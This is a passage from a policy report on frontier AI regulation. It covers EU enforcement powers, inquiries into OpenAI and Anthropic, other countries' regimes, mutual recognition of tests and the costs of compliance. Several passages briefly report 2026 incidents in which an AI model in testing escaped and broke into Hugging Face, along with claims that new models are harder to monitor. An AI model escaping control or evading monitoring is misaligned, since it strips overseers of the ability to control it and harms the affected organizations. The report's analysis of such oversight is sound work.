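The first list of signatories had 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral (Kroet, 2025). A September 2026 copy of the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21, including Anthropic. Many of those 21 do not build frontier models. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). TechInformed noted that no Chinese developer was on the first list, and none of the best-known Chinese developers is on the later copy.

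Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews (2025). Meta still has to comply with the Act. Refusing gave it some freedom to choose its methods, but left it without an agreed way of proving that they are adequate. It also missed a year of leniency, because the AI Office had promised that until August 2026 it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they were slow to carry out their commitments.

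### What the Commission can do

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to companies' models. Before then, it depended largely on the companies' cooperation. IAPP reported that OpenAI had offered access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for Mythos.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for a model's weights, source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the testers are doing. These powers go much further than the access the FRONTIER Act guarantees its verifiers.

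The Commission, not the developer, chooses any outside experts who carry out an evaluation. When judging their independence, it must consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This avoids the worst conflict of interest in the American audit rules, but it also shrinks an already small pool of experts, because many of the best evaluators work for developers.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence that, at first sight, the company has broken the Act. The harm can be far smaller than the FRONTIER Act's 50 casualties or $1 billion. The regulation sets no expiry date for these measures, so Congress's 45-day limit on provisional orders would protect developers better. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce risks, or ask it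 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Cobalt, which has about $27 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is around $800 million, more than twice what it would pay in ordinary fines under the FRONTIER Act for one violation that continued for a full year. For Birch, the mid-sized laboratory, 3% is $12 million, so its maximum is €15 million. Aster has the same maximum, which is more than it earned in three years.

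A company has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before it can be fined. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, which is a more thorough review than a Washington court would give an emergency order.

The Commission intends to use these powers sparingly. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice". The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready, it will be less able to make use of its right to see a model's weights.

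### The first requests and the argument about testing

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, says they were sent on August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

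Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it had sent questions on safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions on copyright and training data to about 20 companies (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The recipients included Chinese companies. The Commission also sent guidance on how an external evaluation should work. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but these were titled "Simple request for information", so it is not certain that the companies had to answer.

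*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on how many incidents had happened over the summer, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

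Any case could depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, and OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face. A Commission official argued that the Act applies if a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This is a bold reading, because a company that loses control of a model during testing has not offered it to anyone.

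The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that arise from a model's development. The Code's commitments also cover a model's whole life, including before release. But a court might hold that these duties begin only when the company puts the model on the market. If so, the EU would have a gap in its rules before release, when the 2026 incidents happened, despite its much stronger powers over released models. Lawmakers could close this gap by applying the security and incident rules from the day a training run crosses 10^25 operations.

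Safety groups and one industry body want the Commission to move faster. Uuk reported that, in an open letter, The Future Society and two other organizations called for full enforcement and warned that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face breach with silence (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

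### What industry asked for in Brussels

Larger companies and their associations mostly wanted more time. In June 2025 CCIA Europe, the Brussels office of the American association, asked EU leaders to pause the Act. The next month, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the rules for general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include companies and national trade associations, focused on high-risk systems and argued that companies could not prepare without finished technical standards.

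CCIA's main complaint about American law is that states write different rules. Uniformity is evidently not the association's only concern, since CCIA Europe wanted to pause the AI Act even though it is one law for 27 countries.

The companies got part of what they wanted. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It did not postpone frontier developers' duties. It also banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December 2, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

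Lobbying probably contributed to the delay. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* noted growing pressure from business and lobby groups when the Commission proposed it. But there were other causes. The standards were late, and LB.ua's *Єврокомісія допускає відтермінування частини положень закону ЄС про штучний інтелект* (2025) reported that Virkkunen had said in June 2025 that some parts of the law might have to wait if standards and guidance were not ready. The Trump administration was also pressing for looser rules. The Commission attributed its proposal to practical problems that consultations had revealed. Since industry took part in those consultations, nobody can neatly separate its influence from the practical problems it described.

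It is just as hard to tell what companies won in the Code. The European Commission (2025) explained that the third draft had 16 commitments for systemic-risk models and dropped the numerical performance indicators planned earlier. The final safety chapter has ten commitments, but the lower number overstates how much the drafters cut, because they merged several commitments and kept outside evaluation and whistleblower protection as smaller parts of others. CCIA Europe still called the result a disproportionate burden. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that developers had privileged access to the drafters, though access alone does not prove that the developers changed the text.

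### Australia

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten "mandatory guardrails", including risk management, testing, human oversight, record-keeping and compliance checks. They would have applied to AI in high-risk settings and to advanced general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee all the uses of those models. The government offered three ways to enact the guardrails: amending existing laws, passing a framework law, or writing a separate AI act.

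Australia adopted none of the proposals. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and voluntary guidance, along with a new AI Safety Institute. Industry bodies such as the Business Council of Australia had argued for building on existing law. But the Productivity Commission, the government's economic adviser, had also recommended pausing the proposals until officials had checked existing laws for gaps, so the associations were not the only influence.

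The 2026 Medicare incident exposed one such gap. Australian law on critical infrastructure requires operators to report serious cyber incidents, but an operator cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed, and the developer may be the only one that knows. The original guardrails might not have helped much either, because they focused on preparing and documenting AI systems and set no deadline for warning victims. A short law requiring foreign and domestic developers to notify affected Australian organizations would address the problem more directly than reviving all ten guardrails.

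### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It combines support for the AI industry with rules on high-impact uses, labels for generated content and safety duties for very large models. The accompanying decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations and includes criteria for how advanced the technology is and how serious its effects could be. This resembles the combined test that BSA wants in the United States. Developers above the threshold must assess and reduce risks and have a system for responding to incidents.

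In October 2025, three months before South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect, BSA submitted comments on amending it (*BSA's 「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 (2025)*).

The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which Cobalt earns in less than half a minute. The government also promised to wait at least a year before imposing any fines. Officials can investigate and order corrections, which gives companies some reason to comply, but a developer that wanted to ignore the safety duties would lose more from bad publicity than from the fine.

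### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the strongest government testing teams in the world, but Britain has no law specific to frontier AI. The institute can't stop a model's release or make its developer submit it for testing. The European Commission has broad legal powers but is still building its testing operation.

The latest British initiative is also voluntary, and companies face no legal penalty for breaking its principles. LaCasse reported on December 4 in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had accepted ten principles for responsible development. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted them after King Charles invited companies to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland.

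Voluntary access has worked reasonably well while developers wanted the institute's expertise and approval. It is least reliable when a company suspects that a test will delay a valuable product, which is also when access matters most. Britain could keep the institute as an adviser and still pass a short law guaranteeing its access to the largest models.

### Recognizing each other's tests

A developer selling worldwide could face a European evaluation, an American audit and a British test of the same model. Under mutual recognition, each government would accept some of the others' results. Drug regulation is an encouraging precedent, though progress was slow. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but the arrangement was not fully working for human medicines until 2019, after officials had examined each other's inspectors. Each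 side still decides for itself whether to approve a drug.

The same division would suit frontier AI. Suppose British testers find that Cobalt's model helps amateurs complete 15% of the steps in making a dangerous virus. Washington and Brussels could both use that measurement, even if one considered 15% acceptable and the other did not. They would need to agree on several things first:

- the exact version of the model, with the same safeguards and tools;
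- the test method, the effort testers put in, and their access to the model;
- the testers' qualifications and independence;
- secure ways to share results that might help an attacker;
- when a result expires, and how a government can withdraw recognition from a careless tester.

Auditor independence could be the hardest issue to settle. California's law allows an auditor to join Cobalt a few days after auditing it, and EU regulators would have good reason to distrust such an audit.

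Compliance audits are also harder to reuse across jurisdictions than tests. An Illinois audit of Cobalt would not show whether Cobalt's risks are acceptable under the Code. But the auditor's evidence, such as test logs and interviews, could still save a second auditor weeks of work. Governments could start by recognizing evidence from each other's audits and leave recognition of the conclusions for later.

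The American associations' clearest requests are for common standards, and both CCIA and BSA have recommended international ones. The AI Act offers a possible way to get them, because a developer that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. If European bodies adopted an international standard, developers could use one set of procedures in several markets. But these bodies sometimes write their own, as they did with the quality-management standard for high-risk systems, even though ISO had already published one for AI.

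Common standards would not be enough unless each government also agreed to accept results from abroad, which is politically difficult at the moment. Soares reported that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a competition law. According to Uuk, Virkkunen is pursuing international rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Technical agencies could start smaller, for example by running the same test on the same model and comparing their results.

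## What oversight costs and what it does to innovation

Tests, audits and incident reports cost developers money, and they cost more when several governments each require their own. Trade associations make the broader claim that regulation harms innovation. This combines five separate claims, some of which could be true and others false. The opposing view, that regulation helps innovation, combines two more.

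| Claim | What would test it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance is expensive | Developers' spending on staff, tests and audits | Probably small next to the cost of training; no published measurements for a frontier law |
| Rules delay releases | Release dates before and after a law | Unmeasured; likely if a law requires approval first |
| Rules keep small firms out | How many start-ups form and raise money | Supported for privacy law; mostly contradicted for frontier laws, apart from indirect effects |
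| Rules help foreign rivals catch up | The gap between American and foreign models | Unmeasured; the best-known case came before the American laws |
| Rules slow adoption | AI use by similar firms under different rules | Unmeasured |
| Rules build trust and so raise adoption | Sales of audited and unaudited models | Unmeasured; plausible in theory |
| Rules prevent costly failures | Incidents before and after a law | Too few incidents to tell |

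### What compliance costs a developer

Official estimates for California's SB 53 covered the state's costs but not developers'. The California Assembly's Appropriations Committee reported in August 2025 that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff. Under that version of the bill, incident reports went to the Attorney General and annual audits were required from 2030. The legislature then moved the reports to another office and dropped the audits, but the Senate's final floor analysis repeated the figures. There seems to be no official estimate of developers' costs under New York's RAISE Act either.

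SB 53's supporters told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". If they were right, the law added little cost, because the largest developers already employed people to write safety frameworks and test models. It would also have required little new safety work, although it made existing promises enforceable.

The European Commission estimated companies' costs under its draft AI Act, but for high-risk systems rather than frontier AI. It expected the Act to add 6–10% to investment in those systems, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Later papers often give higher numbers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cite estimates of up to 17% of a system's cost, and up to €400,000 for some systems.

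The 17% comes from a 2021 study for the Commission, which assumed a system that cost about €170,000 to develop and a company that was not yet doing anything the Act required. That is roughly €29,000 per system. The €400,000 must come from a different case, since it is more than twice what the whole system cost. Neither number helps much in estimating costs for a frontier developer, whose training run might cost $139 million at the rental price used earlier. Taking 17% of that gives $24 million, but this assumes that paperwork grows in proportion to computing power.

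Counting the people a developer would need is more useful. Suppose Birch, the invented mid-sized laboratory, employs ten compliance staff at $400,000 each and pays an auditor $2 million. It spends $6 million a year, which is 1.5% of its revenue and 0.5% of its AI spending. If the giant Cobalt employs 40 such people, pays its auditor $5 million and pays an IVO $10 million, it spends $31 million, or about 0.1% of its revenue. The burden is therefore heavier for Birch relative to its revenue. These salaries and fees are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more before compliance rivaled the cost of training a model.

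NetChoice fears that audits would expose trade secrets, one of the costs that would not appear in a compliance budget. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told the Washington Examiner that going without outside verifiers was the greater risk, but neither he nor NetChoice estimated the size of these risks. One leaked training method could cost a developer more than decades of audit fees, so companies may care more about the security rules for auditors than about the fees.

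### What a delay costs

A delayed release can easily cost more than the paperwork. In the earlier example, Cobalt expected $14 billion in profit from two years of selling a new model, or about $19 million a day. If Cobalt had to delay the release by 30 days and a newer model still replaced this one on the original date, it would lose about $575 million. If the two years of sales began and ended a month later, the loss would be mostly interest, about $115 million at 10% a year. Customers would also wait a month for any benefits from the model.

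The risk of delay therefore depends on the type of law. Under the FRONTIER Act, neither the transparency report nor the IVO's regular assessment would hold up a release, though a developer might choose to wait for a favorable assessment. Senator Cantwell's plan would require a model to pass an audit before release, so the release date would depend on the auditor's schedule.

In the clearest case of a government taking frontier models off the market, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, rather than a law specific to frontier AI. Customers lost access to two models for more than two weeks. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published what it lost through that shutdown or through the incidents and training pauses of the same summer. Those figures would help in estimating the cost of regulation, because failures also delay products and a fair estimate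 would subtract the cost of the delays that regulation prevents.

### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

The largest figure in the American debate concerns AI adoption and comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener. The paper estimates that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off from 2026 through 2035. About $561 billion would come from extra tax revenue and $39 billion from cheaper government contracts.

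Wagener calculated the tax revenue in three steps:

1. He took a projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035.
2. He spread the gain over ten years, starting at $47 billion in 2026 and reaching $659 billion in 2035. The total is about $3.2 trillion.
3. He multiplied it by 17.3%, the historical average of federal revenue as a share of GDP.

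For contracts, Wagener assumed the government would spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. Workers who use AI are 15% more productive, according to CCIA's own research, and he assumed uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 3% saving, or $39 billion.

The main problem is in the second step, where Wagener credited preemption with the entire effect that Penn Wharton projected for AI. His calculation implies that if state laws stay in place, AI will add nothing to the American economy before 2036. CCIA makes a weaker claim in its own text, predicting that without preemption "most" of the benefits would arrive too late to count.

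Penn Wharton warned that it was premature to project AI's effect on the federal budget, but estimated that AI could reduce deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, according to Knowledge at Wharton. CCIA thus attributes more money to removing state AI laws than its source attributes to AI.

The Congressional Budget Office expects AI to raise growth even without preemption. Its forecast (CBO, 2026) assumes that current laws generally stay the same, and it includes faster productivity growth as more businesses adopt generative AI. AEI, a conservative research institute, puts the effect in that forecast at 0.1 percentage points. If that is an annual boost, it adds up to about 1% by 2036, or two-thirds of the gain that CCIA says depends on preemption.

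The result is proportional to the share of AI's growth that depends on preemption, with every ten percentage points of that share worth $56 billion in tax revenue. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Tax revenue | Cheaper contracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA's original | $561 billion | $39 billion | $600 billion |
| Half the adoption effect, for tax revenue only | $281 billion | $39 billion | $320 billion |
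| Half the adoption effect, for both parts | $281 billion | $20 billion | $300 billion |
| A fifth of AI's growth depends on preemption | $112 billion | $39 billion | $151 billion |

The last row uses the same 20% that Wagener assumed for contractors, so it is closer to a consistent version of his method. But the 20% is only an assumption, and his multiplication is correct only if an extra 20 of every 100 workers start using AI. If half of all workers already used AI and adoption rose by a fifth, only ten more of every 100 would start, and the saving on contracts would be about $20 billion.

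Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), also by Wagener, had put the total at up to $269 billion. He assumed a larger productivity gain of 25%, which made the contract savings $65 billion, but he counted AI's contribution to GDP as a flat $120 billion a year. The new total is more than twice as high mainly because he assumed that the GDP gain would grow every year, and he had no new measurement of how state laws affect adoption.

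The fixed tax rate is a questionable assumption because federal taxes fall more heavily on wages than on profits. Growth that shifts income from workers to shareholders may therefore bring in less than 17.3 cents per dollar. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports on a model from Yale's Budget Lab in which a slow boost from AI barely changed federal revenue in 2030, while rapid growth with a falling labor share raised it by $216 billion. CCIA's figure for 2030 is $47 billion. Like Penn Wharton's scenarios, Yale's estimate the effect of AI in general, not of any particular law.

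CCIA's $600 billion estimate also assumes that Congress would displace every state law aimed at AI. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would mostly displace three frontier safety laws, so almost none of that amount applies to it, even if the rest of the method were sound.

The reasons CCIA gives for slower adoption are still plausible. A vendor that must build different features for different states will ship later, and an insurer may refuse to cover a product that could bring heavy penalties in one state's courts. Economists could test whether a state law on hiring software slows adoption by comparing AI use in similar firms on either side of the state's border, before and after the law passed. This method would work poorly for frontier laws, because a developer usually sells the same model in both states.

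Jordan Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cited a Common Sense Institute projection that Colorado's 2024 AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in output. Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so the projection can't be checked against actual results. The Act was also not a frontier law, so even an accurate projection would be little evidence of what frontier safety rules would cost.

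### Small firms and frontier laws

R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) argued, as CCIA does, that state rules hurt small companies most. It warned of higher barriers to entry, higher prices and fewer challengers, but gave no figures.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, provides good evidence that this can happen. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared venture funding in Europe and the United States and found that European technology firms, especially young ones, did worse after the law took effect.

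These are serious losses, though many of the apps that left had few users, and neither study put a value on the privacy people gained. The results transfer poorly to frontier AI because the GDPR applies to almost any company that handles personal data, including a two-person app studio. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose no duties on that studio unless it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. If training costs $139 million, spending $1 million on compliance adds less than 1%, which is unlikely to determine whether anyone starts a frontier laboratory.

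Opinion surveys are also limited evidence of how frontier laws affect innovation. In 2022 appliedAI, a German initiative, asked 113 European AI start-ups about the draft AI Act. Half expected it to slow innovation, and 16% were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI development. The start-ups were predicting their reaction to a draft, and many were worried about its rules for high-risk systems. Frontier laws do not contain those rules. A count of the start-ups that actually moved would be better evidence.

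Frontier laws can still affect small firms indirectly. If Cobalt has 72 hours to report an incident, it may require its business customers to alert it within 24 hours. It may also restrict how they use the model, or demand a right to inspect their records. Dune, the fictional accounting-software company, would then have contractual duties that the law itself doesn't impose. Dune could negotiate over them, but it has much less bargaining power than Cobalt.

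The effect on prices is probably tiny. If Cobalt passed on its entire compliance cost, its prices would rise by about 0.1%, or $1,000 for a customer that spends $1 million a year.

The law's effect on open-weight models could matter far more. Dune built its product on one, and the model's developer might stop publishing weights if the law held it responsible for what others did with them. Dune would then have to buy access to a closed model or switch to an older one. Dune also faces a direct risk because the FRONTIER Act's wording on fine-tuning is unclear, and Dune might itself count as a frontier developer. The small-firm argument is therefore a much better reason to write clear rules on fine-tuning and open weights than to spare Cobalt an audit.

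A threshold can also discourage growth. French firms cluster just below 50 employees, the size at which a number of labor rules begin. A laboratory might stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, or spend just under $1 billion in 36 months, to stay below a threshold. With so few companies near the thresholds, an economist would have trouble telling whether a laboratory did this to avoid regulation or because of an ordinary budget limit.

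*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supports a narrower version of the industry's argument. It says that harmonizing rules across jurisdictions is critical to reducing developers' compliance burdens, and that states can pioneer new policies while working toward that goal. The common federal filing suggested earlier would achieve some of this harmony without removing any state's safety rules.

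### Competition with China

Industry groups often argue that domestic rules help foreign rivals. ACT | The App Association, which represents software companies, supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, arguing in part that conflicting state rules would weaken America's position in international AI negotiations. The R Street coalition wrote that state rules put the country at a disadvantage to global competitors. Neither claim measures how much any rule has slowed an American developer.

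DeepSeek released R1, China's best-known AI success, in January 2025, a year before SB 53 took effect, so American frontier laws cannot explain how R1 came so close to OpenAI's o1. Export controls on chips may have slowed Chinese developers, and distillation and better algorithms may have helped them, but requiring developers to publish a safety framework affects none of these.

A future rule could still shrink American companies' lead. If every new model waited 30 days for approval, American releases would come a month later, but the delay would not grow as long as developers could train the next model while they waited. A rule that slowed research itself by 5% would put a developer about five weeks behind after two years and ten weeks behind after four. Legislators concerned about China should therefore worry more about rules that interrupt training and internal research than about a short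 review before release.

American law has less power over a laboratory that publishes its model weights from abroad. If an American company has to pass a test and a Chinese competitor does not, customers may switch to the less carefully tested product. That is a good argument for applying the same tests to any model sold in the United States, though weights that anyone can download would remain hard to control.

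Some safety rules protect the American lead. A rival that steals a model's weights gets the results of years of research at once, so the security measures in a safety framework serve both safety and competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows that companies have cited competition when asking for more government involvement. In policy submissions, OpenAI and Anthropic both emphasized foreign threats and proposed that federal agencies build the capacity to assess powerful models quickly. The paper argues that capabilities spread too fast for deregulation to secure a lasting lead.

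### Whether rules can help innovation

Supporters of regulation sometimes claim that it makes innovation possible. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) contends that the EU's approach can turn "perceived burdens into competitive advantages". It is a position paper and does not measure whether companies under the AI Act sell or invent more than others, so the claim deserves the same skepticism as CCIA's.

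*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses an economic model of two companies, one that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for sale. Both benefit from a safe product, but each would prefer the other to pay for safety. A strong enough standard that binds both companies can leave both better off, because each can invest knowing that the other must too. A weak standard that binds only the specialist can make the product less safe, since the first company may cut its safety effort and leave the specialist to meet the requirement.

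This result is relevant to BSA's request that each company have duties suited to its role. In the model, rules for deployers are a poor substitute for rules for developers. But the model has only two companies and assumes that a regulator can measure safety and punish failures, which IVOs may find difficult with catastrophic risk.

Audits could also raise adoption by increasing trust. A hospital that cannot test a frontier model itself may be more willing to buy one that an independent auditor has examined. Illinois's audits could provide some evidence from 2028, if researchers compare customers' choices before and after the first reports. But all the large developers will have audits at about the same time, so it may be hard to separate the audits' effect from other changes in the market.

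The case for preventing failures rests on the scale of the possible harm. Suppose oversight costs the industry $500 million a year, and a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, as in the Cobalt example. Oversight then pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of catastrophe by 0.025 percentage points, or one chance in 4,000. Many people would readily believe that it does, but no study could detect so small a change. A critic can just as reasonably believe that audits reduce the risk by less, and that people die in the meantime because medical research is slower.

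Smaller failures should be easier to measure. Breaches of other companies' systems happened several times in 2026, and they interrupt work and damage customers' confidence. If developers reported near misses as well as serious incidents, researchers could eventually see whether stronger controls reduced them, which would provide some of the evidence now missing from the debate over innovation.

### Whether large developers want rules that burden rivals

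Critics of regulation often suspect that leading developers support it to keep competitors out. This would be an example of what economists call regulatory capture, in which companies shape public rules to serve themselves. They can do this by obtaining rules that hurt rivals or by weakening the rules that apply to them.

Research on AI has focused more on the risk of weak rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasized the wrong goals. Fifteen identified agenda-setting as a way companies gain influence, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Because this evidence comes from interviews, it shows what informed people suspect rather than how often companies succeed.

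Another study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), searched news articles about major international AI events for corporate influence and identified 27 established patterns of it. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compared the methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Reporters favor conflict and cannot cover private meetings, so the study shows that these methods exist, but not how much they changed any law.

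The most detailed data come from public comments to federal agencies. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organizations cited significantly more research and legal sources. This does not fit one theory of regulatory capture, which holds that companies overwhelm officials with technical material.

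Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through comments alone. They did not study lobbying or meetings, and a comment can influence an official without citing anything. They also describe a separate analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments involved no change to the binding text. Comments may be the wrong place to look for industry influence.

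The record on frontier laws in several respects fits poorly with the suspicion that large companies support regulation to burden their rivals. The Senate's final floor analysis lists BSA, CCIA, CTA and TechNet as opponents of SB 53. The revenue threshold was raised after industry objections, which freed smaller developers from the heaviest duties. A large company trying to burden its rivals would have wanted a lower threshold. Meta, one of the largest developers, refused to sign Europe's Code of Practice.

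Anthropic and OpenAI support some binding rules, and they could gain from them even without intending to hurt anyone. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that soon after the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors, and the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated. Websites mostly dropped the smaller suppliers. A hospital choosing between Cobalt and Birch might similarly prefer the one with the larger legal department.

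The suspicion is most plausible for rules that a large developer can meet and a smaller one cannot, such as slow licensing or a ban on publishing weights. It is least plausible for duties that apply only to the largest companies, such as the FRONTIER Act's IVO assessments. The framework and annual audit that the Act would require from Birch fall between these. By the earlier figures, compliance would take more than ten times as large a share of revenue at Birch as at Cobalt, but Birch's models could be just as dangerous. The auditor pool suggested earlier would narrow the difference if it charged developers in proportion to their revenue.
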